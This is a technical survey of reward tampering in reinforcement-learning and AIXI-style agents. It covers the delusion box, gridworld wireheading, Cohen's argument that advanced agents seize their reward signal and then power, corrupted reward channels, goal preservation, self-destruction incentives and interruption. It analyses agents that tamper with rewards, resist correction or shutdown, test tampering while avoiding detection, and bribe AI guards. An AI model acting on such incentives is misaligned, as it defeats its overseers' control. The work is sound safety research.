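Suppose that honest work earns a steady reward of $\bar r$ per step. Tampering takes $n$ steps, during which the agent earns nothing. With probability $p$ it succeeds and yields a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise the agent never earns anything again. The steps after the $n$th carry a share $\gamma^n$ of the total discount weight, so tampering has the higher expected utility when

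$$p\,\gamma^n>\bar r .$$

If tampering is certain to succeed and takes three steps, the left-hand side is 0.729 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.970 for $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that earns 0.8 per step by doing the task would therefore keep working if $\gamma=0.9$ but tamper if $\gamma=0.99$.

The same calculation shows why punishment may fail. A designer might write a reward function that gives 0 as soon as it detects tampering, but this function can punish the agent only until the agent replaces it. If the replacement takes three steps, the agent loses only three rewards, which a far-sighted agent will accept. Everitt and Hutter conclude that punishing corruption isn't effective against agents with a high ability to cause it. Punishment can still deter an agent whose tampering would probably fail, because a low $p$ reduces the left-hand side at any discount factor.

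### The delusion box

The delusion box is an imagined device that sits between an agent and the world and gives the agent complete control over its percepts. At each step the agent submits a small program along with its ordinary action, and the box runs this program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. The box stands for any mechanism that allows such control, such as access to the hardware that delivers the reward. Ring and Orseau used it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to examine four agents that are modelled on AIXI and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

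The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step, even if the agent gets nothing when the box doesn't exist. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest work earns the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

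$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an honest reward of 0.5 this threshold is 2/3, and for 0.9 it is about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as their argument requires. Hibbard, restating the argument, likewise notes that exploration can push $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. But Orseau proved that AIXI-type agents may stop exploring too early, so this assumption needs support.

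It often has some, because a harmless trial can be very cheap. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work and has 100 steps left, and one trial would show whether the box exists. If the box exists, the agent can collect 100 in total, and if it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and still collects 49.5. Since honest work throughout is worth 50, the trial pays off once $P$ exceeds about one per cent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes a similar point about wireheading in general. A purely Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with it, to find out whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or only on the number that someone enters at a certain keyboard. (Ordinary reward data can't settle this, for reasons that the next section explains.)

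The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility function gives 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If the box can produce suitable observations in $n$ steps and reaching the goal honestly takes $m$ steps, a probability $P>2^{\,n-m}$ is enough for the agent to use the box. For $n=3$ and $m=10$, any probability above 1/128 is enough. Building the goal into the agent therefore doesn't prevent tampering if the goal refers only to observations.

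The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. It only has to learn that it has such a box, which takes fewer mistakes than learning how the rest of the world works. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight on the remaining environments. If all environments with a box together have a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, about 10 errors are enough to learn that one exists. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, learning it completely may take about 1,000 errors.

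Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to eliminate as many candidate environments as possible by some distant time. Observations it has written itself can't help, because all environments with a box would return the same output for the same program. The agent has to look at the world outside the box to find out which environment is real. Strictly, the argument covers only an agent that already knows how the true environment will respond, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than as rigorous theorems.

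Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI, because it alone behaves as intended. This holds only if the designer intends it to gather knowledge. A designer who wants a clean room gains little from an agent that avoids deceiving itself but isn't trying to clean. Ring and Orseau also use deterministic environments, so their agent can't get stuck on noise like the agent in the earlier example that kept pulling the left lever.

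When they use the box, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only its reward and keep its observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but note that the agent doesn't lose its ability to reason or to receive information. A designer therefore can't count on tampering to make such an agent harmless.

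If the reward depends on the same observations that the agent needs for planning, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the reward function has a separate sensor, because the agent can then fool that sensor without distorting the observations it uses to plan.

### Demonstrations in small worlds

The software implementation of AIXI-type agents mentioned earlier includes a demonstration of reward tampering. A Bayesian agent walks through a maze looking for a dispenser that gives out large rewards. One square in the maze lets it modify its own sensors so that every later percept contains the largest reward the software can handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until this square is within six steps, then goes straight to the square. After that, every action gives the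 maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

The agent heads for the square before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the square's effect. The demonstration therefore confirms that a reward maximizer acts on such an opportunity when it knows of one, but doesn't test whether the agent would discover one by itself.

The same software also shows how knowledge seekers can get stuck. In a maze where the dispenser gave reward at random and everything else was predictable, agents that sought unpredictable percepts stayed at the dispenser once they found it. After 200 steps they had explored about two thirds of the maze on average.

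Everitt and colleagues describe two other gridworlds and work out what an optimal reward maximizer would do in them. In one, the agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area, but the user wants only diamonds there. The reward per diamond and the reward per rock are each set by a number that switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. The initial values wrongly give rocks the higher reward, but the user corrects them if the agent comes past. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the total reward is 0 under the corrected values and 2 if both values are +1. The optimal agent therefore sets both to +1 and pushes both diamonds and rocks into the goal area.

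In the other world, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

The rules of the first world don't mark the two numbers as a reward function, so for the agent, changing them is a way to earn reward just like pushing a diamond. It counts as tampering only because the designer intended the numbers to stay under the user's control. AIXI is in the same position, because its hypotheses don't record which ways of getting a high reward the designer would approve of.

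### Why the problem grows with capability

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward. Tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent only if the agent can tamper and doing so increases the reward it observes. The second condition may hold even for a weak agent that can't tamper. As the agent becomes more capable, it can tamper with more links in the causal chain. A simple cleaning robot can only turn its camera away, while a more capable one may also be able to edit files on the computer that calculates its reward, or deceive the person who gives the reward.

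Better planning has a similar effect even if the agent gains no new abilities. In the maze, the agent ignored the special square while it was more than six steps away. With a longer planning horizon and the same goal, it would have changed course sooner. A more capable agent may also have a higher chance of success $p$ and need fewer steps $n$, and both favour tampering under the inequality $p\,\gamma^n>\bar r$.

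Greater capability can also raise the honest reward $\bar r$, which makes tampering less attractive. If an agent comes to earn 0.95 per step honestly, tampering has a higher expected return only when $p\gamma^n$ is above 0.95. But honest reward is limited by how well anyone can do the task, while successful tampering can yield the maximum however hard the task is. The difference between the two rewards is therefore likely to remain largest for difficult tasks, where people most need capable agents.

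In 2021, Everitt and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. They mentioned one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". They expected tampering to become more common as agents improved, and left open whether it requires advanced causal reasoning. An agent that learns by trial and error might repeat whatever raised its reward without understanding why it worked. The section on trained neural networks covers incidents since 2021.

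An obvious defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. The designer also can't isolate the process completely, because judging whether an agent has completed a realistic task requires a complex mechanism that receives information from the agent's environment. The robot with the vinyl records, for example, didn't need to break the encryption because it could reach the person holding the remote control.

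## Why reward data leave the goal ambiguous and what follows for power

An agent that has never tampered with its reward has no direct evidence that tampering would increase it. If it has learned that reward comes from clean floors, it expects to gain nothing by overwriting the number in its reward register. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will also consider the possibility that reward comes from the number itself. Both explanations fit its past rewards equally well, and the agent has a reason to find out which one is right.

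### Two explanations of the same rewards

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box is always right, the designer doesn't have to worry about a badly written reward function or a supervisor who misjudges results.

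The agent has to infer from its history where the reward comes from. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Plainer names are the world hypothesis and the signal hypothesis.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged however long the agent works honestly.

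Only an event that makes the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees can separate the hypotheses. Suppose someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.8. The agent receives a 1, as the signal hypothesis predicts and the world hypothesis does not. It can't receive 0.8 instead, because the reward comes through the camera. Experience can therefore refute the world hypothesis but not the signal hypothesis. As Cohen, Hutter and Osborne put it, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

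The signal hypothesis has several versions. The reward might equal the number in the camera's view, the number the reading program sends down a wire, or the number in a memory cell. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera doesn't distinguish between these versions, but all of them imply that the agent can get reward without improving the world.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already applied a version of the argument to AIXI. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They expect this hypothesis to come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true, but on-policy convergence doesn't guarantee that while the agent only works honestly. The 2022 argument supplies the missing step, that the agent has a reason to run a test.

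### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent considers the world hypothesis nine times as likely as the signal hypothesis. Honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step. Tampering yields 1 per step if the signal hypothesis is true, and 0 otherwise. The agent has 1,000 steps left and weights them equally.

Tampering on every step has an expected total of only 100, against 800 for honest work. But a single step of tampering reveals which hypothesis is right. If the world hypothesis is right (probability 0.9), the agent loses 0.8 on that step, an expected loss of 0.72. If the signal hypothesis is right (probability 0.1), the agent earns an extra 0.2 on each of the 1,000 steps, an expected gain of 20. Testing raises the expected total from 800 to 819.28, so the agent runs the test even though it is 90 per cent sure that tampering is worthless.

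In general, let the odds be $k$ to 1 in favour of the world hypothesis, let $\bar r$ be the honest reward per step, and let $N$ be the number of steps left. A one-step test then pays off when

$$N>k\,\frac{\bar r}{1-\bar r}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 36. An agent with only 10 steps left would lose 0.72 for an expected gain of 0.2, so it leaves the camera alone.

A longer test has a similar effect. Suppose the agent needs several steps to set it up and earns nothing in the meantime, whichever hypothesis is right. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worth running only if it takes 24 steps or fewer.

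The risk of being caught is a more serious deterrent. Suppose the operators may notice the test and, if they do, switch the agent off for good. Knowing which hypothesis is right raises the expected reward per step from 0.8 to 0.82, so the test lowers the agent's expected total reward if the chance of discovery is above about 2.4 per cent. A longer future doesn't change this, because the agent also has more to lose. The argument therefore works only if the test sacrifices little reward and is very unlikely to get the agent switched off.

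An accident can provide the same evidence without the agent having to seek it. If the camera misreads the box and the agent can tell, the signal hypothesis will have predicted the reward correctly and the world hypothesis will not. The agent's operators would have to prevent every such error to keep the two hypotheses equally well supported.

### The assumptions behind the argument

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022), an essay that followed the article, Cohen restates its six assumptions and defends each of them. In simplified form, they are:

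1. An advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including how its reward comes about.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on them.
3. Its prior probably has no large bias against the signal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
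6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the assumptions about hypotheses and rational learning by construction, but for other agents they need a defence. Cohen imagines an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. It can't do well unless it uses the first few rounds to find out what produces reward. Critics reply that a trained system may perform well without trying to obtain reward at all (see the section on trained neural networks). Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks such as chess. He also doesn't think rational learning is inevitable, since he has designed a pessimistic agent that lacks it. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the rational learning assumption fails for at least 40 per cent of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers would run, though he deliberately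 biased his estimates towards optimism.

A strong enough bias towards the intended explanation would stop the argument at the third assumption. In the inequality above, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the odds against the signal hypothesis. If that hypothesis needs a program 30 bits longer than the intended explanation does, the universal prior puts those odds at about a billion to one. With an honest reward of 0.8, a test is then worthwhile only if the agent has more than 4 billion steps left, which is 136 years at one step per second but only 50 days at a thousand steps per second.

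Cohen agrees that a bias of this size is likely in a closed world. For a program that has only played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records the results. He expects the bias to be much smaller for an agent that does useful work in the real world. Such an agent has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the signal hypothesis needs little extra description. He adds that an agent that dismissed this hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ones too, and so perform worse.

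This last point is weaker than the others. A designer could in principle penalize one kind of hypothesis and leave the rest of the prior alone, and the dogmatic prior showed that a bias of 7 bits can have a large effect. In practice, it is hard to find the right programs to penalize, and the bias also has to favour the right explanation. Cohen describes a chatbot convinced that its goal is to hear users say things like "perfect, that's great". It sees no need for a test, but it would still gain by interfering with its microphone.

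One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that tampering doesn't count by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen answered that marking them also requires a signal, such as a button press. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward equals the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data as well as the world hypothesis does. He left open whether enough such exceptions could make the signal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider. But they wouldn't complicate every version of it. If the operators send a 0 whenever the paper is in place, the hypothesis that reward equals the number at the end of the wire fits those data without any exception.

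Punishment during training can deter an agent that expects to be caught, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid a test it believes nobody will notice.

Cohen argues that denying the assumption that some test would lose the agent little reward means claiming that no such test exists among all the things the agent could do. He thinks designers are unlikely to be able to rule out every such test. But the agent also has to find one and, if the penalty is permanent shutdown and the other numbers are as above, be about 98 per cent sure of getting away with it.

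He also concedes that the argument requires a test to be possible, which the original list didn't state separately. If an agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, the two hypotheses predict the same observations from then on. The agent would then try to satisfy both where it could, putting a 1 in front of the camera and protecting it while also trying to raise the number on the box.

### From the reward signal to power

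Suppose the agent has run the test and now expects a reward of 1 per step for as long as it controls what the camera sees. Holding up a sheet of paper won't work for long, because people will notice, remove the paper and probably switch the agent off.

One of the interviewers objected that editing its own code should be much easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the edit alone isn't enough, because an agent that sets the memory cell holding its reward to 1 still expects to lose that reward when someone shuts down the computer the next day. Whichever part of the signal the agent controls, it gains by preventing interference. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter connect this to Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which goals in general are easier to achieve.

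The agent never reaches a point where its reward is secure enough. In Cohen's example, it can raise the probability of keeping maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Over a billion steps, this is worth 900 steps of full reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future rewards together count as much as 100 undiscounted steps, so the same improvement is worth less than a ten-thousandth of one step's reward. Only a far-sighted agent would therefore make real sacrifices for the extra security. But once the maximal signal arrives automatically, the agent may not have to sacrifice anything, because its actions are free for other uses and its reward isn't reduced by the energy or materials they consume. Cohen mentions that such an agent might build a defence against comets.

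The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the article as concluding that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. One reader of Cohen's essay could follow the argument as far as interference with the reward, but didn't see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. The step to catastrophe depends on the agent's unlimited demand for security and on the assumptions that it can take control and would win a contest with people.

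Those two assumptions provide limited support. The lack of a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that it is possible, though it is a sensible reason for caution when a mistake would be fatal. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is hard, and he doesn't expect human-level AI to be an existential threat unless it helps to build something more advanced. In his essay, "dangerously advanced" AI means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. Such an AI could defeat people almost by definition, so the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build one. The argument explains why a capable agent would have a motive to seize control, but not how it would become capable enough to do so.

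An agent that still believes the world hypothesis may also seek power, to keep the number on the box high. With a magic box this would be good by definition, since the number tracks how good the world is. In a more realistic setup, a person types in how satisfied they are. An agent that believes its reward depends on the person's satisfaction has a reason not to take over the world, because the person would probably object. The agent loses this reason once a test refutes that belief.

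If honest work already earns nearly the maximum reward, the agent has less to gain from a test. With odds of 9 to 1 and an honest reward of 0.99, a test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 891 steps left, compared with 36 for a reward of 0.8. If the honest reward is exactly 1, the agent gains nothing from the test itself, but it still benefits from greater security because its reward could later fall. An agent that wanted only a fixed total reward would likewise try to make that total more certain.

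Cohen thinks an agent almost sure of maximal reward would avoid risky new actions, such as taking its own computer apart. In the essay, he also considers capping the honest reward at 0.9, so that a prediction of 1 would reveal a plan to tamper. If the agent has to avoid this alarm, he expects it to aim for the highest reward that won't trigger it.

A designer can also limit what the agent can do. A chess program chooses from about 20 moves each turn and can hardly use them to send messages or seize a power station. Cohen considers physical isolation promising when the agent also cares only about rewards it receives before anyone opens the door (see the section on limiting optimization). He is less hopeful about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards would also seize their own reward signals, the most capable agent can offer them maximal reward forever in return for not interfering,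 and they have no reason to refuse. This objection applies only to guards that are reward maximizers with long horizons. Cohen also considers rewarding one agent for thwarting another, but he thinks the balance would be unstable because a small advantage for either side could decide the contest.

### Agents that treat reward as evidence

A natural response is to build an agent that pursues what the reward stands for and uses the rewards it receives only as evidence about that goal. Such an agent would have no reason to put a sheet of paper in front of the camera. But Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that ordinary reward data may not be enough for it to learn the goal.

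They use a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot r(s)$, which measures what the designer wants, but the agent observes

$$\hat r(s)=C_s\big(\dot r(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may change the reward in a different way in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. In the shower, $C_s$ therefore turns every true reward into a 1. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

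"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward $\dot r(s)$ becomes $1-\dot r(s)$ and the corruption function compensates for the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. If showering is really worth 0 and baking cakes is worth 1, the mirror image swaps those values. The robot therefore behaves identically in both environments, and over 1,000 steps its true rewards in the two add up to 1,000. If it earns 700 in one, it earns 300 in the other. Dividing its time equally between the two activities guarantees 500, which is the best any policy can guarantee.

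This may seem to ask too much, since real corruption isn't completely arbitrary. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make the problem easier:

- Some states may be known to be safe from corruption, and only a limited number of the other, "risky" states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach every state from every other state and can stay wherever it likes, so it never falls into a trap.
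- High true rewards are common. At least half of the risky states, for instance, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" does not assume that the observed reward is always close to the true reward. In its shower and boat race examples, the observed reward is high while the true reward is close to zero.

Even with these assumptions, Bayesian agents can fail almost completely. Everitt and colleagues consider one agent that maximizes observed reward and another that maximizes expected true reward. For any number $n \geq 2$ of risky states, they construct a class of environments in which both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, or 0.9 with ten risky states.

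Suppose these ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting all of them, the agent that tries to maximise true reward settles on the state that looks best given its prior and the data, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But that state may have a true reward of 0.1, while the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. This possibility satisfies all the assumptions, because only two states are corrupt and high rewards are as common as before. However often the agent revisits the ten states, it will see the same observed rewards, so in that environment it loses 0.9 of true reward per step forever.

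The theorem concerns the worst environment in a class built for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that a Bayesian agent does badly on average under its own prior. An agent that starts with a well-founded suspicion of showers may do well, but that suspicion has to come from the designer or from another kind of data, because the rewards can't supply it.

The earlier test doesn't help this agent either. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera shows how the signal travels, which is all a reward maximizer needs to know. An agent that cares about true reward needs to know what the designer values, and the test provides no information about that. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reports a related result that when rewards depend on hidden states, the agent's task is unlearnable in general, even under assumptions that rule out traps.

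According to Everitt and colleagues, the failure occurs because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, every observation of the shower's reward comes from a corrupted sensor. Decoupled data would give the robot a second source, such as someone in the kitchen it could ask what showering is worth.

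## Self-modification, death and interruption

In the previous sections, the agent could interfere with its camera, its reward and the people around it, but its own program stayed the same. A robot with access to its own files could also rewrite the part that contains its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will avoid doing this, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) formalized this argument and found that it works for only one of three ways an agent might evaluate its future.

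### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's abilities by letting it make any such change at any time. They imagine, for example, a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

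Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, and let $\pi$ be the policy it is considering. The three value functions differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in who the agent assumes will choose its later actions.

- The hedonistic value function scores each future step with the utility function the agent will have by then, $u_{k+1}$ for step $k$.
- The ignorant value function scores every future step with the present function $u_t$. It assumes that the agent will keep following $\pi$, whatever changes it makes to itself.
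- The realistic value function also uses $u_t$, but it predicts the actions of the policy that the agent will really have after the change.

Suppose good chess has a utility of 0.6 per step, careless chess has a utility of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discount weights add up to 10. The agent can submit the command together with one more good move. Afterwards it values every position at 1, so it has no reason to play well, and we assume it plays carelessly.

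| Value function | Without the command | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with a constant function that always gives maximal utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that always making this switch is optimal for the agent, whatever else it does in the world. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximal utility, and may be hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

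The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it expects to go on playing good chess either way. It may therefore change or damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Agents whose designers assumed that actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant. AIXI fits this description, since its formula selects the best action at every later step as if nothing could alter the agent that does the selecting. (Predicting such alterations would require a model of its own computation, which is a subject of the next section.)

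Only the realistic agent rejects the command. The theorem for this agent is that if its first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. At each step of the proof, choosing a successor that would respond badly to some percept lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. An agent that has acted optimally so far therefore won't choose it. The successor it does choose may still behave badly after histories that will never occur, and the agent may adopt a faster program that makes the same choices.

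Hibbard proved a similar result in 2011, but he assumed that the agent changes itself only if it gains by doing so. His proof shows that some optimal policy leaves the agent's goal unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Designers need the 2016 theorem's stronger result, which covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since the realistic value function is also their measure of performance. The result is mainly useful for identifying the conditions that Omohundro's argument requires. The agent must be able to predict the effects of a change to itself and must judge them by its present goal. In the model, the agent also knows exactly which actions modify it. An agent that had to learn this from experience could damage itself while learning.

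### What goal preservation protects

Everitt and Hutter point out that a realistic reward maximizer protects its utility function, which is the sum of its rewards, but not the reward function that calculates them.

Suppose someone offers a reward-seeking cleaning robot two changes. The first would make it care about clean floors regardless of reward. The robot refuses, because its successor would sometimes give up reward to clean a floor. The second would keep its drive for reward but make its reward function always return 1. The robot accepts, because its successor would still seek reward and would receive more of it. Goal preservation therefore protects the disposition that leads to reward tampering. An agent that scored imagined futures with its present reward function would refuse the second change too, because a new reward function would give its successor a different goal. Even a realistic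 chess program may still alter the program that runs the chessboard, however, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its input percepts.

Everitt and colleagues give three examples of how preserving a goal can also be harmful. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the agent is supposed to learn what people want by updating its utility function, it will prefer to stop learning, since later versions would lead it to do things that its present function rates lower. And if the designers added an exploration scheme to overcome AIXI's premature caution, the agent may remove it, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

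Deliberately making the agent ignorant avoids the first problem, because such an agent doesn't resist when its designers correct its reward function. Everitt and Hutter call ignorant agents "self-corruption unaware" and list their disadvantages: they don't protect their goals from hackers, take less care when rewriting their own code, and have no interest in improving themselves. They also note that an ignorant agent won't resist being turned into a realistic one, but a realistic agent will resist the reverse. A single accidental or hostile change could therefore be hard to undo.

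### Death as missing probability

The most drastic change that can happen to an agent is that it stops existing. AIXI already has a way to represent this, although nobody designed it for the purpose. Its universal mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

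$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

In this model, an agent dies when it receives no further percept, because without one it can't act again.

Percepts that never arrive add nothing to the expected sum of rewards. Martin and colleagues proved that each policy's value is therefore the same as it would be in an ordinary environment where death leads to a permanent state with reward 0. The agent values death at exactly 0, even though its designer never assigned death a value.

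Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains an example by Wyeth and Hutter in which an agent has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so the value is

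$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3},$$

and the agent prefers the safe action.

Subtracting 3 from every reward means that action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1 if the agent survives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Here, the value of always choosing action 1 falls by 3, to −2, but the value of always choosing action 2 falls by only 1, to −1/3, because the agent expects to be alive for only a third of its discounted future. The agent therefore now prefers action 2, which may end its existence.

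Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards can't be negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer can remove this dependence on the sign of the rewards by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts along with the others.

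They also suggest using the effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a serious design challenge. Such an agent gains nothing from a shutdown if someone soon restarts it, so it has an incentive to make the shutdown permanent, possibly by harming the people who could restart it.

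An agent that doesn't know its environment also has a problem estimating its risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. AIXI also considers a safe environment that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. The agent survives each step with probability 0.9 in the true environment and 1 in the safe one, so survival shifts the odds towards the safe one, by a factor of about 194 after 50 steps. Martin and colleagues proved that as AIXI survives, its estimate of its risk of death from the actions it takes approaches zero, whatever the real risk is.

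This confidence doesn't extend to actions the agent avoids. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and everything else is safe, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe. The threat of permanent shutdown can therefore still deter an agent from a kind of tampering it has never tried, but each attempt it survives makes the threat less credible.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. Under this interpretation, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything, but the world may continue. The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these programs tend to stop when the agent would die.

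Under this reading, the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history, so a hypothesis describes a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent then needs a rule for choosing a policy without knowing which distribution is correct. Wyeth and Hutter examine the rule that values each policy by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

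In their example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step after the predictions stop. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to action 1, which is still worth 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −5/3 and −2, and the agent still prefers action 2. The shift lowers both values by the full 3 because every distribution in the set describes a complete future. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give 0 at every step. Action 2 would again be worth 2/3, less than action 1, but the shift would still not reverse their order.

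A third approach rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Action 2 then appears completely safe, and always choosing it is worth 2. The same incomplete predictions give values of 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on the interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they note that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Any claim that AIXI fears death because of its missing probability therefore depends on a choice of interpretation that the mathematics doesn't determine. An agent can still avoid shutdown for a different reason, if it has hypotheses that explicitly predict blank observations and rewards of 0 once its computer is off.

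### Learning under interruption

Operators often want to stop an agent temporarily. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out to fetch a box then earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its operators consider the outdoor work more important. With other rewards, a robot might learn to disable the stop button.

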